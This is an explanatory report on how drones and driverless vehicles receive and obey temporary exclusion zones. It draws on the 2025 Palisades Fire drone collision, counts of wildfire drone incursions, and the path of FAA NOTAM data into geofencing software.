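# How autonomous drones and vehicles comply with temporary exclusion zones

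## What is a temporary exclusion zone, and who can declare one?

A temporary exclusion zone is an area that an authority closes to some or all aircraft or vehicles for a limited time. Aviation regulators close airspace around wildfires, disaster sites, big sports events and presidential trips. On the ground, police, fire services and road agencies close streets around burning buildings, floods and roadworks. These closures were developed for human pilots and drivers, who can read a notice or see an officer's raised hand and turn round. A drone on a programmed route or a driverless car has to get the same information in a form that software can use, often when it is already under way.

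### The Palisades Fire

At about 10:29 on the morning of January 7, 2025, a caller in Pacific Palisades, a hillside district of Los Angeles, reported a huge fire behind the hill. Aircraft were dropping water within 15 minutes, according to the city fire department's after-action review, LAFD's *Palisades Fire* (2025). Two Super Scoopers from Quebec, planes that skim up water and drop it on the flames, joined them at about 11:14. Small drones fly at the same height as such aircraft, which often work only a couple of hundred feet above the ground, according to *UAS Incursions* by the National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG), which sets standards for US fire agencies.

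The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had closed the airspace over the fire by 11:43 that night with a temporary flight restriction (TFR), the American term for a temporary exclusion zone in the air. The FAA (2025) gave the purpose as "a safe environment for fire fighting aviation operations" and listed the Los Angeles fire department as the contact. It issued another TFR the following afternoon and another at 8:18 on the morning of January 9.

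At about one o'clock that same day, a drone hit one of the two Quebec planes, according to the fire department (HeliOps, *Drone strikes firefighting aircraft over Palisades Fire*). The drone's pilot, a man from Culver City, had launched it from the top floor of a parking structure in Santa Monica to look at the fire damage. He flew it more than a mile and a half toward the fire and lost sight of it. The plane landed safely with a hole of about three inches by six in its left wing. The repair cost at least $65,169, according to prosecutors (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone*, 2025).

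A temporary closure involves four jobs. Someone with the legal power must declare the zone, and someone must deliver its details in time to the person or software controlling each machine. That person or software must obey it, and someone must check afterwards that they did. Over the Palisades, the FAA declared a zone more than once and published the coordinates, though prosecutors left open in their announcement whether the pilot had looked at them. The pilot did not obey, and the checking began only after the plane had landed, when maintenance staff found the hole. The FBI then investigated.

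Which job failed matters for preventing the next collision, because better maps won't stop a pilot who ignores them, and heavier fines won't help if the pilot never got the notice. A person flew this drone by hand, as with most drones that have broken wildfire restrictions, so the case only partly applies to autonomous machines. Those machines depend on the same declaration and published coordinates, but how they come to obey or violate a restriction is different.

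### What a TFR contains and what the law allows

A fire chief cannot close US airspace. According to FAA's *Temporary Flight Restrictions (TFRs)*, part of the agency's standing orders to its staff, the FAA's administrator has "sole and exclusive authority" over navigable US airspace. FAA's *Temporary Flight Restrictions in the Vicinity of Disaster/Hazard Areas* lists those who may request a closure, including military commands, state civil defense directors, the Forest Service, law enforcement agencies and the civil authorities that run relief flights. The manager of the regional air traffic control center, which was Los Angeles Center for the Palisades fire, can usually grant the request. A closure for a police incident needs advance approval from the FAA's security operations director, and one to keep sightseers away needs approval from headquarters.

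The FAA then publishes the TFR as a NOTAM, an official notice to pilots. The Palisades notice of January 7 is typical. It contains:

- an area, here a polygon with five corners, each given by latitude and longitude to the second;
- a height, here from the surface to 7,000 feet above sea level;
- a start and an end, in universal time;
- a telephone number and a radio frequency for the people running the operation;
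- the legal authority, here section 91.137(a)(2) of Title 14 of the federal regulations.

For the Eaton Fire, which broke out on the other side of the city the same evening, the FAA (2025) used a simpler shape, closing a circle with a radius of five nautical miles up to 10,000 feet. Both areas start at the surface, so their ceilings hardly matter to a small drone, which US rules generally limit to 400 feet above the ground.

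The FAA closes airspace over disasters mainly under Section 91.137 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Temporary flight restrictions in the vicinity of disaster/hazard areas* (2014). The section lists three purposes for which the FAA may act, and the purpose it invokes determines who may still fly inside the closed area.

| Paragraph | Purpose | Who may still fly inside |
|---|---|---|
| 91.137(a)(1) | Protect people and property from a hazard associated with an incident on the surface | Only aircraft taking part in the relief work under the direction of the official in charge on the scene |
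| 91.137(a)(2) | Provide a safe environment for disaster relief aircraft | Those relief aircraft; aircraft carrying law enforcement officials; flights on an approved instrument flight plan; flights that must use an airport inside the area or cannot avoid it because of weather or terrain, if they notify the FAA, do not hamper relief and are not there to watch; accredited news crews who file a flight plan and stay above the relief aircraft |
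| 91.137(a)(3) | Prevent unsafe crowding by sightseeing and other aircraft above an event of great public interest | Incident or event staff and law enforcement; flights on an approved instrument flight plan; airport and weather cases, if not there to watch; accredited news crews who file a flight plan |

The FAA used the middle paragraph, the one for relief aircraft, for both Los Angeles fires. It is less strict than the first paragraph, but its exceptions are awkward to put into software. On the web page for the Palisades notice, the FAA barred all pilots "except as described" and cited the paragraph, so readers have to look up the regulation to learn who is exempt. The FAA's summary in its order to staff leaves out the condition that news flights stay above the relief aircraft unless the official in charge decides otherwise, so anyone who turns these rules into code should start from the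 regulation.

Drone pilots fall under the same rules. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight restrictions in the proximity of certain areas* (2016) requires anyone acting as a "remote pilot in command" to comply with sections 91.137 through 91.145 and with section 99.7, which covers security instructions. During the January fires, the FAA said the ban covered all other aircraft, "including drones", according to FLYING's *Air Traffic Disrupted as Wildfires Continue to Rage in Southern California*. But several of the exceptions are for aircraft carrying people, such as police officers or reporters, and the only one that plainly fits a small drone is the exception for aircraft working under the official in charge.

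Other sections cover emergencies in the air traffic system, presidential travel, space launches, and air shows and major sports events. A federal statute, 49 U.S.C. 44812, allows restrictions that apply only to drones. The FAA can also set up a TFR to protect a drone from other aircraft when it flies beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), meaning that its pilot cannot watch it directly. NWCG's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* warns fire commanders that their own aircraft may be unable to enter such a TFR. The FAA has a procedure for resolving the conflict when a fire starts beneath one.

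### Closures on the ground

No single body has the power over roads that the FAA has over the air. During the Palisades Fire, the incident commander made closing the road up to the Highlands neighborhood the police's priority at about 11:52. The city's Emergency Management Department issued the first evacuation orders at 12:07. Cal Fire, the state fire agency, listed closures on the Pacific Coast Highway in its *Incident Update Palisades Fire* and referred readers to the highway patrol for changes. Drivers and companies running driverless cars had to combine information from several agencies.

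Ground closures also differ from TFRs in that people inside have to get out while fire engines get in. Shortly before noon, with the fire spotting across a main junction, police told motorists to abandon their cars. The resulting gridlock kept fire engines from getting up Palisades Drive, and at about 14:15 commanders decided to clear the vehicles with a bulldozer. As far as the fire department's review shows, all of these cars had human drivers, but a driverless car stopped in the same lane would have blocked it too.

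Roadworks are the most predictable case because road agencies usually plan them days ahead, although crews shift the cones during the work. At the other extreme, emergency officials in California can send a driverless-car company an emergency geofencing message naming an avoidance area, and the company must then keep its cars out of that area. Like a TFR, which has no visible boundary, an avoidance area may have no physical markings at its edge. A police cordon has tape, cones or a parked patrol car, which a vehicle's cameras may detect even if no data arrived.

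### Why temporary zones are harder to obey than permanent ones

Permanent restrictions, such as those around airports, stay in place, so manufacturers can load them into a map once and correct them when convenient. A zone over a fire is not stable in this way. The FAA wants more permanent restrictions for drones, and FAA's *Designation* (2026) proposed a process for the owners and operators of certain fixed sites to request them, ten years after Congress called for one.

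TFRs come with short notice, and sometimes with none. Of four that the FAA issued for the Los Angeles fires between the night of January 7 and the morning of January 9, two took effect before the agency issued them, by thirteen minutes and by five. The other two gave pilots three minutes and two minutes. The FAA issued the Palisades notice, described at the start of this report, at 11:43 p.m. with a start time of 11:30. On that notice alone, a pilot who checked everything and took off at 11:35 was in closed airspace eight minutes before the FAA announced the closure. Software cannot obey a zone that nobody has published, so the fairest demand on a machine already in the air is that it react quickly once the notice is issued.

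The shape changes too, so a map that was correct in the morning could be badly wrong by evening. The fire covered 771 acres at 14:11 on the first day and 2,920 four hours later. On the afternoon of January 8, the FAA (2025) drew a new area whose western limit was about seven miles beyond the old one. Its notice the next morning (FAA, 2025) kept the same corners and moved the end time by about fifteen hours. The city enlarged its evacuation zones eight times after the first orders, and different Cal Fire bulletins list anywhere from a handful of districts to dozens.

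The published end time of a closure is also unreliable. The first of these Palisades notices was set to end on January 20, local time, and the next two on January 22 and 23, but the fire was not contained until January 31. FAA staff must issue a revised notice if the closure has to last longer, and cancel it when the requesting agency no longer needs it. If the need has obviously passed and nobody has asked for a cancellation, they must check whether the closure is still needed. A drone whose software treats the end time as fixed may therefore enter too early or stay out unnecessarily.

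Zones declared for different reasons can also overlap in time. When the Palisades Fire broke out, a TFR for VIP movement was already in force in Southern California, and another followed that afternoon. Van Nuys Airport's *VNY Airport Advisory Notice 2025 002* (2025) warned pilots that the times "may be fluid".

Exclusion zones also have exceptions for responders. The Forest Service flew 2,483 percent more drone flights on active incidents in 2025 than in 2019, according to *Busy airspace* (Avitt, 2026). The same zone must therefore admit the fire crew's drones while keeping out a sightseer's. Software that barred every drone would ground the aircraft the closure is meant to help, so it must check who is flying as well as where.

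An incursion is unauthorized entry into a zone. Fire agencies use the word a little more broadly, since NWCG also counts a drone that interferes with operations where no TFR exists. Incursions remain common. KIRO 7's *Private drones continue to hamper firefighting efforts in Spokane* (2026) reported at least 26 in a few days in August 2026.

### From hand-flown drones to robotaxis

The usual technical means of keeping machines out of these zones is the geofence, a boundary on a digital map that software compares with the machine's position. A blocking geofence stops the machine from entering, while a warning geofence only alerts the operator, the person or company responsible for the drone or fleet. The operator of a hobby drone is normally the person holding the controller, and the operator of a driverless car fleet is a company whose staff may be hundreds of miles away.

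A geofence has to do more as the machine does more by itself. With a hand-flown drone, like the one over the Palisades, the pilot chooses the path and the electronics mainly keep the aircraft steady, though many such drones fly home by themselves if they lose the radio link. Other drones follow a route that the pilot has programmed, while the pilot watches and can take over. In beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) flight, the pilot sees only what the aircraft sends over the data link, and one person may supervise several aircraft. A driverless car plans its own path through traffic using its sensors and map, and remote assistance staff advise it without steering. A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries passengers for hire.

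US law still places the duty on a person. Under FAA guidance, reprinted in Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.47 Flight restrictions in the proximity of certain areas*, a drone pilot has to check for NOTAMs before each flight. This is sensible for a hobbyist who flies for twenty minutes, though imperfect given the start times over Los Angeles. It suits a drone on a long route beyond visual line of sight much less well, and a single check before departure isn't enough for a robotaxi that runs all day.

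## How often do drones enter wildfire zones, and why?

Wildfires provide the best record of what happens when drone pilots don't check for restrictions or ignore them. US agencies have counted drones over fires for about ten years, but they don't all count the same thing, and the highest figures come mostly from two fires in Los Angeles.

### What the figures count

The US Forest Service recorded 218 drone sightings over active wildfires in 2025, according to Avitt, who writes for the agency. Of those, 184 were incursions into the closed airspace around the Eaton and Palisades fires. Avitt compares the 218 sightings with 125 incidents reported nationwide over seven years, which the drone news site DroneXL (2026) dates to 2018 through 2024. The one-year total is 74 percent higher than the seven-year total, not 174 percent higher as DroneXL reports.

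These figures are variously labelled sightings, incursions or incidents, and a drone sighted over a fire has not necessarily entered a closed area. Excluding the Los Angeles fires, the Forest Service total for 2025 is 34, compared with an earlier average of about 18 a year. That is nearly double, but far less than the twelvefold increase the full totals suggest.

Detection equipment probably explains much of the Los Angeles figure of 184. Fire agencies usually learn of a drone when somebody sees it and files a form. After the January 9 collision, the FBI and the county's fire and sheriff's departments formed a task force with equipment that detects a drone as soon as its pilot turns it on, and the team made 49 detections and intercepts in one day. A May 2025 warning quoted in Unofficial Networks' *Why You Should Never Fly Drones Around Wildfires* (2025) put the year's incursions at 18, with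 17 in California, so that count cannot have included the 184.

The lower count, 53 incursions in 2025, comes from the agencies that coordinate firefighting across the country. It appears in the Interior Department's *No Drone Zone Near Wildfires* (2026) and on a National Interagency Fire Center (NIFC) graphic described in UPR's *Drone incursions over the Spokane fires are the latest example* (2026). DroneDJ's *Drone incursions in firefighting airspace are on the decline* (2020) and SAN's *Drones forced firefighting aircraft to stop efforts 10 times in 2024* (2024) give older NIFC figures. The U.S. Forest Service reported its own early figures to Congress in *Drone Incursion Interference with Wildfire Suppression Activities on Federal Lands* (2021).

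| Year | Interagency count | Forest Service count |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 41 | 22 |
| 2017 | 36 | 29 |
| 2018 | 28 | 19 |
| 2019 | 21 | 10 |
| 2020 | about 21 by October | 13 |
| 2021 | 23 | |
| 2024 | 21 by mid-September | |
| 2025 | 53 | 218 |
| 2026 | 19 by July 20 | 67 by late August |

The two columns can't be combined into one series. The interagency count was higher than the Forest Service's every year from 2016 to 2020, but only about a quarter of it in 2025. The early Forest Service figures also run by fiscal year and cover only incursions that interfered with aviation, so the agency's counts of 13 for 2020 and 218 for 2025 aren't directly comparable.

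In the interagency count, incursions fell by about half between 2016 and 2019 while hobby drones were becoming more popular, stayed near 20 in the later years with available figures, and then passed the 2016 record in 2025. The Forest Service told Congress in 2021 that its outreach to pilots seemed to be working. Outreach may well have helped, but the count also depends on where the fires burn. Dave Mundwiler, who flies the small plane that leads airtankers to their drops, told Avitt that drones are now sighted at some point during most fires, especially where houses meet wild land.

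### Spokane and the other fires of 2026

The Interior Department had counted only four drone incursions by May of the 2026 season. On August 1, three fires broke out in and around Spokane, in eastern Washington. They destroyed about 800 buildings, and the FAA put temporary flight restrictions over five areas.

Accounts differ on how many drones followed. KIRO 7 reported at least 26 incursions "since Saturday", August 1, which seems to be a total for several days. *Inside the Counter-UAS Response to Drone Flights Over Spokane Wildfires* (Magill, 2026) cites a sheriff's department statement that an FBI task force detected 26 unauthorized drones on Sunday, August 2, and 13 more on Monday. Doug Hicks, a sheriff's deputy on the task force, said the 26 came within seven hours. The figure of 26 in one day is the better one because the department and Hicks were closest to the equipment.

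Other counts are roughly consistent with the sheriff's. *Law enforcement officials in fire-impacted zones push for grounding drones* reports that the state's Department of Natural Resources spoke of at least 40 drones on the Monday, which looks like the two-day total of 39, rounded up. By Wednesday the task force had detected 41 in four days, White (2026) reported in *41 unauthorized drones detected over Wash. wildfire response in 4 days*. A spokesman for the team managing the fires told UPR of "in excess of 21" on a single day, which is lower than the sheriff's number but doesn't contradict it.

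FireRescue1's *Civilian drones ground aircraft battling Wash. wildfires* (2026) adds that four of the Sunday drones flew directly in the path of working aircraft. If the Forest Service's national total of 67 includes all 41 Spokane drones, then all other fires in the country accounted for only 26 by late August. One city with detection equipment can dominate a year's figures, as Los Angeles did in 2025.

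Elsewhere the record consists of single events, some of them thinly documented:

- In July, a drone hit a Los Angeles police helicopter while crews fought a brush fire in Encino. The collision temporarily grounded the helicopter, according to FireRescue1's *Drone strikes LAPD helicopter during Calif. brush fire* (2026).
- In August, a drone flew at the Eight Mile Fire near Cedar City, Utah. County officials threatened on Facebook to ground the aircraft, but they did not say afterwards whether they had, as Ryan (2026), in *Drone Interferes With Utah Wildfire Response*, noted.
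- Drones grounded tankers and helicopters twice in one week that month over the Frijoles Fire in New Mexico, according to DroneXL (2026).
- Around the start of September, two drones limited the air response to a fire in Garland County, Arkansas. Officials released neither the length of the interruption nor anything about the pilots, according to Ryan (2026), in *Drones Ground Arkansas Firefighting Aircraft*.
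- Later in September, a drone temporarily grounded aircraft at the Plaskett and Timber fires in Big Sur, on the California coast, as Kirkwood (2026), in *Unauthorized drone interferes with firefighting aircraft in Big Sur*, reported.

The Utah case should not be counted as a grounding. It shows how easily a warning that aircraft may have to land can be misreported as an actual grounding.

### What one sighting does to an air operation

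Crews follow a checklist when someone sees a drone. The one in NIFC's *Interagency Aviation Mishap Response Plan Insert*, read together with the guidance from NWCG, runs roughly like this:

1. Whoever sees the drone reports the time, its location, height and direction, and the operator if they can see one. The report goes to the air tactical group supervisor, who coordinates the aircraft from above the fire. If no supervisor is flying, it goes straight to the pilots.
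2. Crews warn the other aircraft and the people on the ground, clear the affected airspace and suspend flying there.
3. They notify dispatch and the commanders of the fire, and ask for police.
4. They wait until someone has identified, located or stopped the drone, or until it leaves.
5. Flying resumes. Crews fill in an incursion form, and dispatchers report the event to the nearest air traffic control center.

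Most of the delay comes in the fourth step. Firefighting pilots have no instrument that displays a hobby drone, and Mundwiler compared spotting one at about 150 miles an hour to noticing a bird just before it hits the car. NWCG's *UAS Incursion Protocol* (2024) puts the safety of the flight ahead of any attempt by a fire aircraft to find the operator, so the search falls to police on the ground, who are busy with evacuations during a large fire. Even after the drone disappears, managers may hold the aircraft until they are confident that it won't come back, which is hard to establish because the drone is so hard to see.

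Stoppages vary in length. Avitt says near misses like those Mundwiler and his colleague have had can stop flights for up to 15 minutes. One drone grounded aircraft for about 30 minutes at Spokane on the evening of August 3, and Phil Randolph, an FBI supervisor, told Magill that several aircraft there were grounded for over an hour. At the Wrights Spring Fire in southern Oregon, crews counted five incursions over several days, four of them at night. Magill (2026), in *If You Fly, We Can’t*, reported that three heavy helicopters lost the last hour of their operating period. The fire crew's own drones, which map heat and drop small incendiaries to burn off fuel ahead of the fire, lost a whole night.

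Roughly half to three-fifths of recorded drone incursions stop aircraft, based on Forest Service and NIFC figures. Of the 93 cases that the Forest Service reported to Congress for 2016 to 2020, 56 halted flying, seven moved it to another part of the fire, and 30 only distracted pilots. In 2024, at least 10 of the 21 incursions that NIFC had logged by mid-September stopped aircraft. The Interior Department counts 44 of its 53 incursions in 2025 as having "directly interfered with or threatened" the air operation, but that wording covers near misses and distractions as well as groundings. The agencies' slogan "If you fly, we can't" is a fair warning, though it exaggerates how often incursions stop aircraft.

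Nobody has measured how much harm the lost flying time causes. A missed water drop may make no difference, or it may lead to the loss of a street of houses. Randolph said it was hard to determine whether another hour of flying would have saved another Spokane neighborhood. Aircraft also carry out injured firefighters and bring in food and equipment, so lost flying time can delay those flights too.

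### The Palisades collision and the prosecution

The best documented case is the drone that hit the Quebec government's Super Scooper on January 9, 2025. The pilot was a computer game developer with a doctorate in mathematics. His lawyer told the court that he wanted to see whether the fire had destroyed a friend's house (Courthouse News, *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash*, 2025). He flew a DJI Mini 3 Pro, a small consumer model (AIN, *Drone Pilot Who Crashed LA Fire Bomber Sentenced*, 2025). He launched it in Santa Monica and lost sight of it on the way to the fire.

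The operator did not see his drone hit the aircraft. His lawyer said he had assumed that it had run out of power or struck a tree. The prosecutor answered that the operator admitted the drone was his only after the FBI had searched his home. The fire department puts the collision at about 1 p.m., but Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Canadair CL-415 C-GQBE, Thursday 9 January 2025* (2025) lists it at 2:38 p.m. The FAA's restrictions on drone flights near the fires were in force at both times.

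The two crew members were unhurt. CNN's Muntean, McCleary and Legge cited a report that the collision temporarily grounded every aircraft at the Palisades Fire. The damaged plane was due to fly again on January 14, according to Carey's *Photos Reveal Damage To CL-415 From Drone Strike*. That matches the four days of grounding that the court heard about, counting only the full days between the collision and the planned return.

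Federal prosecutors charged the pilot on January 31 with one misdemeanor count of unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft, which carries up to a year in prison. He agreed to plead guilty the same day. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, he also agreed to repay the Quebec government and the repair company in full and to do 150 hours of community service for wildfire relief.

On September 15, 2025, US District Judge Michael Fitzgerald sentenced the man who crashed a drone into a firefighting plane during the Palisades Fire to 14 days in prison. Prosecutors had asked for 30 days and the defense for none. The judge said that the flight could have brought the plane down, and that deterring other pilots required time in custody, which is rare for a misdemeanor. The sentence also included 30 days of home detention, according to KESQ's *Man who crashed drone into Super Scooper during Palisades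 Fire* (2025).

The drone pilot also had to pay a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution. The restitution was more than twice the repair bill that prosecutors first announced, partly because it included the rent Los Angeles County paid Quebec for the damaged plane while it could not fly.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which normally investigates aviation accidents in the US, left the case to the FBI and does not plan to publish a report or determine a probable cause. The public account therefore comes mostly from the prosecution. Prosecutors focus on what the pilot did and have less reason to establish what the drone's software displayed or allowed. However, the defense said the pilot had relied on DJI's geofence and that it had failed, according to Courthouse News' *LA County man admits to flying drone over Palisades Fire* (2025).

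### Criminal, careless and clueless pilots

Avitt writes that these pilots' intentions often fell into one of three categories, "criminal, careless or clueless". The article doesn't define or quantify these categories. Presumably, a criminal pilot knows the airspace is closed and flies anyway, a careless one knows there are rules but doesn't check, and a clueless one doesn't know that a rule applies.

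The limited evidence about motives suggests that these pilots do not mean harm. At Spokane, Randolph said, some pilots were residents who wanted to know whether the fire had reached their neighborhood, and others no doubt wanted dramatic pictures for social media. The county sheriff, John Nowels, said that most people who take a new drone out of the box don't read the rules. An official at Wrights Spring thought people might see no aircraft at night and assume the airspace was clear. The Palisades pilot seems to have been careless. He knew there was a fire, since he had gone to look at it, and he kept flying after he lost sight of the drone.

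Better data is least likely to reach clueless pilots if they have to look for it. The FAA's list of restrictions and its B4UFLY service for drone pilots are public, but they help only people who already know that drones are subject to restrictions. A notice in the flight app before takeoff might reach the others. A geofence that blocks the flight would be more reliable, because it works even if the pilot has read nothing. Heavier penalties do little for this group except through publicity, which may be how some people first learn of the rule.

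All three remedies can work on careless pilots. A prompt in the app saves them the trouble of checking, and a geofence blocks the flight if they ignore the prompt. Penalties can also deter them, since they know enough to worry about a fine. Judge Fitzgerald used this reasoning, which depends on pilots hearing about the sentence and believing that police would find them.

That belief may not be well founded. Police have found a fair number of pilots where a counter-drone team was present, but officials at Wrights Spring identified none of theirs. At Spokane, the task force told the pilots it found to land, took their details and referred them to the FAA, but made no arrests. The published maximum penalties are also inconsistent. Avitt gives 12 months in prison and a $20,000 civil penalty, an FAA spokesman told Magill two years and fines of up to $75,000, and Nowels spoke of $100,000.

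Criminal pilots already know about the zone, so more accurate data won't keep them out. A geofence that blocks flight stops only those who won't bother to find a drone without one. Detection and prosecution are the main tools left for the rest.

Most wildfires never get a TFR, which limits how much data and geofences can help any pilot. The Interior Department's *As Wildfire Season Continues to Heat up, Interior Partners with Industry*, an older announcement of a trial with drone companies, stated that crews control 98 percent of wildfires within 24 hours, before managers ask for a TFR. NWCG's protocol therefore warns crews that a drone over a fire without a TFR may be flying legally. A pilot who checks carefully on the first afternoon of a small fire may find no restriction, and software that loads only TFRs won't find one either. To cover those hours, the software would need the fire's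 location.

Nobody has published how many incursions belong to each type, so nobody can say which remedy would prevent the most. From the Spokane interviews, I would guess that careless and clueless pilots cause far more than the others, but pilots who agree to land when an officer turns up are a cooperative sample. On March 24, 2026, the House passed a bill that would order the FAA to study wildfire incursions, and it was still in the Senate in late August. A study that sorted pilots by what they knew before takeoff would be more useful than another count of incursions.

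### What these cases say about autonomous drones

In the cases where officials found the operator, a person was flying the drone with a controller. None of these incidents is known to have involved a drone flying itself under a company's supervision, so the figures don't show how often autonomous drones break restrictions. Calculating that rate would also require a count of autonomous flights near fires, and there is no such count.

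The motives don't carry over either, since delivery drones aren't flown out of curiosity about a friend's house. A company that flies a fleet should know that restrictions exist, which rules out most violations caused by ignorance, but it can still be careless, for instance by loading zones only once a day. One missing update could also send every drone on a route through the same closed area, whereas each Spokane pilot made a separate decision.

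A tanker pilot who glimpses a drone can't tell whether a hobbyist or a computer is flying it, and the checklist is the same for both. Crews would therefore lose as much flying time to an autonomous drone that strays into the zone as to a hand-flown one, and could lose more if they don't know whom to call.

The usual way of ending an incursion also depends on the pilot being nearby. At Spokane, the task force's equipment broke the link between drone and controller and displayed the pilot's position, and an officer then went to talk to the pilot. Breaking the link may do little to stop a drone that is following a stored route and needs no controller, and the drone's operator may be in another state.

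## How does a new restriction reach the machine?

A drone on a stored route has no pilot nearby who might see smoke and turn back, so it stays out of a new zone only if somebody sends it the boundary. For a US wildfire, the fire crew sends the boundary to a dispatch office, which passes it to the FAA to publish as a NOTAM. Companies that supply maps and flight apps then pass the boundary from the NOTAM to the drone's software. People enter and check the details by hand until the NOTAM is published, and software handles most of the later steps.

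### From the fire to the FAA

The incident commander, or whoever is supervising the aircraft, usually requests the TFR through the local dispatch office (NWCG, 2026). In its airspace standards, NWCG advises against requesting one every time aircraft fly to a fire. Good reasons to request one include operations likely to last more than three hours, busy airspace nearby, and a fire likely to attract sightseers or hobby drones. Aircraft may already be working over the fire while managers decide whether to request one.

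The dispatcher then fills in NWCG's *Temporary Flight Restriction Request Form* (2026), which has spaces for a center point and radius or for up to eight corners of a polygon. The dispatcher also enters the height, times and contact details that will appear in the notice. The telephone number must work day and night, and the estimated end should be no more than two weeks ahead.

The request normally goes next to a geographic area coordination center, a regional office that moves crews and equipment between fires. Staff there enter a draft on a password-protected FAA website and telephone the FAA's regional air traffic control center. The control center runs through a checklist and forwards the draft to the U.S. NOTAM Office, which approves and publishes it. The fire agency's staff then compare the published notice with their request to catch typing errors.

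A Forest Service spokesman told General Aviation News (2022) that all this can take as little as 30 minutes, depending on the control center and the time of day. That figure excludes the time managers spend deciding whether to request a restriction and the hours before a small fire qualifies for one.

The NOTAM Office accepts positions only in degrees, minutes and seconds, run together in a fixed pattern, so 450700N/1100730W means 45 degrees 7 minutes north, 110 degrees 7 minutes 30 seconds west. Dispatchers may round the seconds to 00 or 30, which can shift a point by up to 15 seconds, or about 1,500 feet north or south. This shift is small compared with seven nautical miles, the minimum radius that NWCG recommends for a typical fire. But a drone flying along the published edge may be inside the area the fire crew meant to close, so operators have reason to add a margin.

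### From the notice to a map

The published notice is a block of abbreviated text. NWCG reprints one from a 2017 fire near Twin Falls, Idaho, in which the FAA wrote the area as "5 NM RADIUS OF 425539N/1152542W", the height as "SFC-10000FT" and the period as "1706291200-1709282146", which runs from noon on June 29 to 9:46 p.m. on September 28, universal time. A programmer can extract these fields fairly easily, but the list of who may still enter is harder to extract.

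If a fire grows and the zone has to grow with it, the FAA cancels the old notice and issues another with a new number. It does the same if the fire crew only changes its radio frequency, which is one reason NWCG advises crews to leave frequency changes until night. The request form has a box for the number of the TFR being replaced, so the dispatcher knows which notices belong together, but software downstream has to work it out. It is safer for the software to add the new zone before it deletes the old one. The drone then avoids too much airspace for a while, but deleting first would leave the fire with no geofence if the new notice were late.

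One fire can also produce two notices at the same time. The FAA divides the country among regional control centers, and a zone that crosses the line between two of them needs a separate TFR for each. A program that counts notices will report two closures where the fire crew asked for one. More seriously, a program that receives only one region's notices may miss one of the zone's two TFRs.

The FAA draws each TFR on its public website and offers the outline as a shapefile, a common format for digital maps. According to the FAA's *About the TFR Website*, the text of the NOTAM contains the details, so pilots must obey the text and use the drawing only as a convenience.

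Sources disagree on how quickly the drawing appears. The FAA tells drone pilots that it updates its list of TFRs in real time. But federal aviation safety officials warned dispatchers in a bulletin, NIFC's *Temporary Flight Restrictions (TFRs) crossing multiple Air Route Traffic Control Center (ARTCC)* (2024), that maps may not show a new, replaced or cancelled TFR correctly until an hour or more after it takes effect. During that time, old and new outlines can overlap, and flight planning platforms may show different results. Both accounts could be right if the text arrives at once and the drawings follow. A geofence needs the shape, so the slower figure is the relevant one for a machine. That figure comes from a warning to staff, and nobody has published an average.

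### From the map to the drone

Many US drone pilots then receive the restriction through an app. The FAA has agreements with companies that supply LAANC (Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability), which gives pilots nearly instant permission to fly in controlled airspace. Some companies also supply B4UFLY, which shows recreational pilots where they may fly. Both services display TFRs.

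In April 2025 the FAA tightened the terms. Its *Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC) USS Performance Rules* (2025) set a maximum time between refreshes for each type of information and require companies to tell users that the information can change and that they should check their planning tools before flight. Aloft, one of the suppliers, updates TFR data "periodically", according to its *About B4UFLY*, and goes a little further by advising pilots to confirm that the data are current through another source, such as the FAA's website or telephone briefing service.

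These warnings leave the last check to the pilot. That works for hand-flown drones, which account for most known wildfire incursions, as long as the pilot reads the warning. An autonomous drone can't call a briefer, so its operator has to build the check into the software or assign it to staff, who then have to reach the aircraft.

How a drone receives new zones varies by product. With a typical consumer drone, the app on the pilot's phone or controller downloads the zones and either displays them or loads them into the aircraft, whose software compares them with its satellite position. A delivery company is more likely to keep the zones on its own servers, check every planned route against them, and send the drone a new route over the data link. Either way, the software can act only on the zones in its latest download, so a drone that loses its link will keep following the old ones.

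### How much does refreshing help?

Suppose the FAA publishes a zone across a drone's route 5 minutes into a 30-minute flight. If the drone downloads zones only at takeoff, its software won't have the new one for the remaining 25 minutes. At 30 miles an hour, the drone could fly more than 12 miles in that time. If it refreshes its zones every 60 seconds, the software will have the new one within a minute, and after half a minute on average, so the drone will fly half a mile or less before the update.

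That calculation assumes that the zone appears in the feed as soon as the FAA publishes it. If it doesn't, the longest the drone can go without the zone is the publishing delay plus the refresh interval, up to the end of the flight:

| Delay between the NOTAM and the feed | Zones downloaded only at takeoff | Zones refreshed every 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 minutes | up to 1 minute |
| 10 minutes | 25 minutes | up to 11 minutes |
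| 60 minutes | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |

In the last row, both drones have landed before either receives the zone. Operators should refresh often because it takes few resources, but this only reduces the delay they control. Refreshing every 10 seconds instead of every 60 saves at most 50 seconds, while the earlier steps can take half an hour or more. Adding the zone's shape to the feed at the moment of publication would save more time, and shortening the request step would save even more.

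The example is also a favorable case for the first drone, because its zone data was current at takeoff. A company that loads zones once each morning could miss a closure until the next day.

### The new NOTAM system and the 2025 executive order

President Trump's June 6, 2025 executive order, *Restoring American Airspace Sovereignty*, mostly concerns detecting and stopping unlawful drones. It also directs the FAA to make NOTAMs and TFRs freely available online in an open format, so that drone makers and others can use them for geofencing and navigation. This would help get restrictions from the notices into drones' maps, but the order doesn't require manufacturers to load the data or make their drones stop at the boundary.

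The FAA was already replacing the systems behind the notices. The US NOTAM System was about 40 years old, and its failure in January 2023 grounded flights nationwide. The FAA shut it down in April 2026 and moved thousands of users to the cloud-based NOTAM Management Service, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Completes Phase One Overhaul* (2026). The FAA planned to retire a second old system, the Federal NOTAM System, later that year, leaving one authoritative source for all NOTAMs. Since the switch on April 18, notices from third-party providers have also come through the new service, as the business aviation association NBAA (2026) had told its members to expect.

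For drones, the useful part is a data interface that other companies' software can query. It had 35 users on December 4, 2025, more than four months before the switch, according to the FAA's *NOTAM Management Service*. The FAA describes the exchange as near real time. If that holds, a company can read a TFR as structured data instead of waiting for somebody to draw it, and the hour's lag that worried the fire agencies should shrink. The FAA has published no measurement of this.

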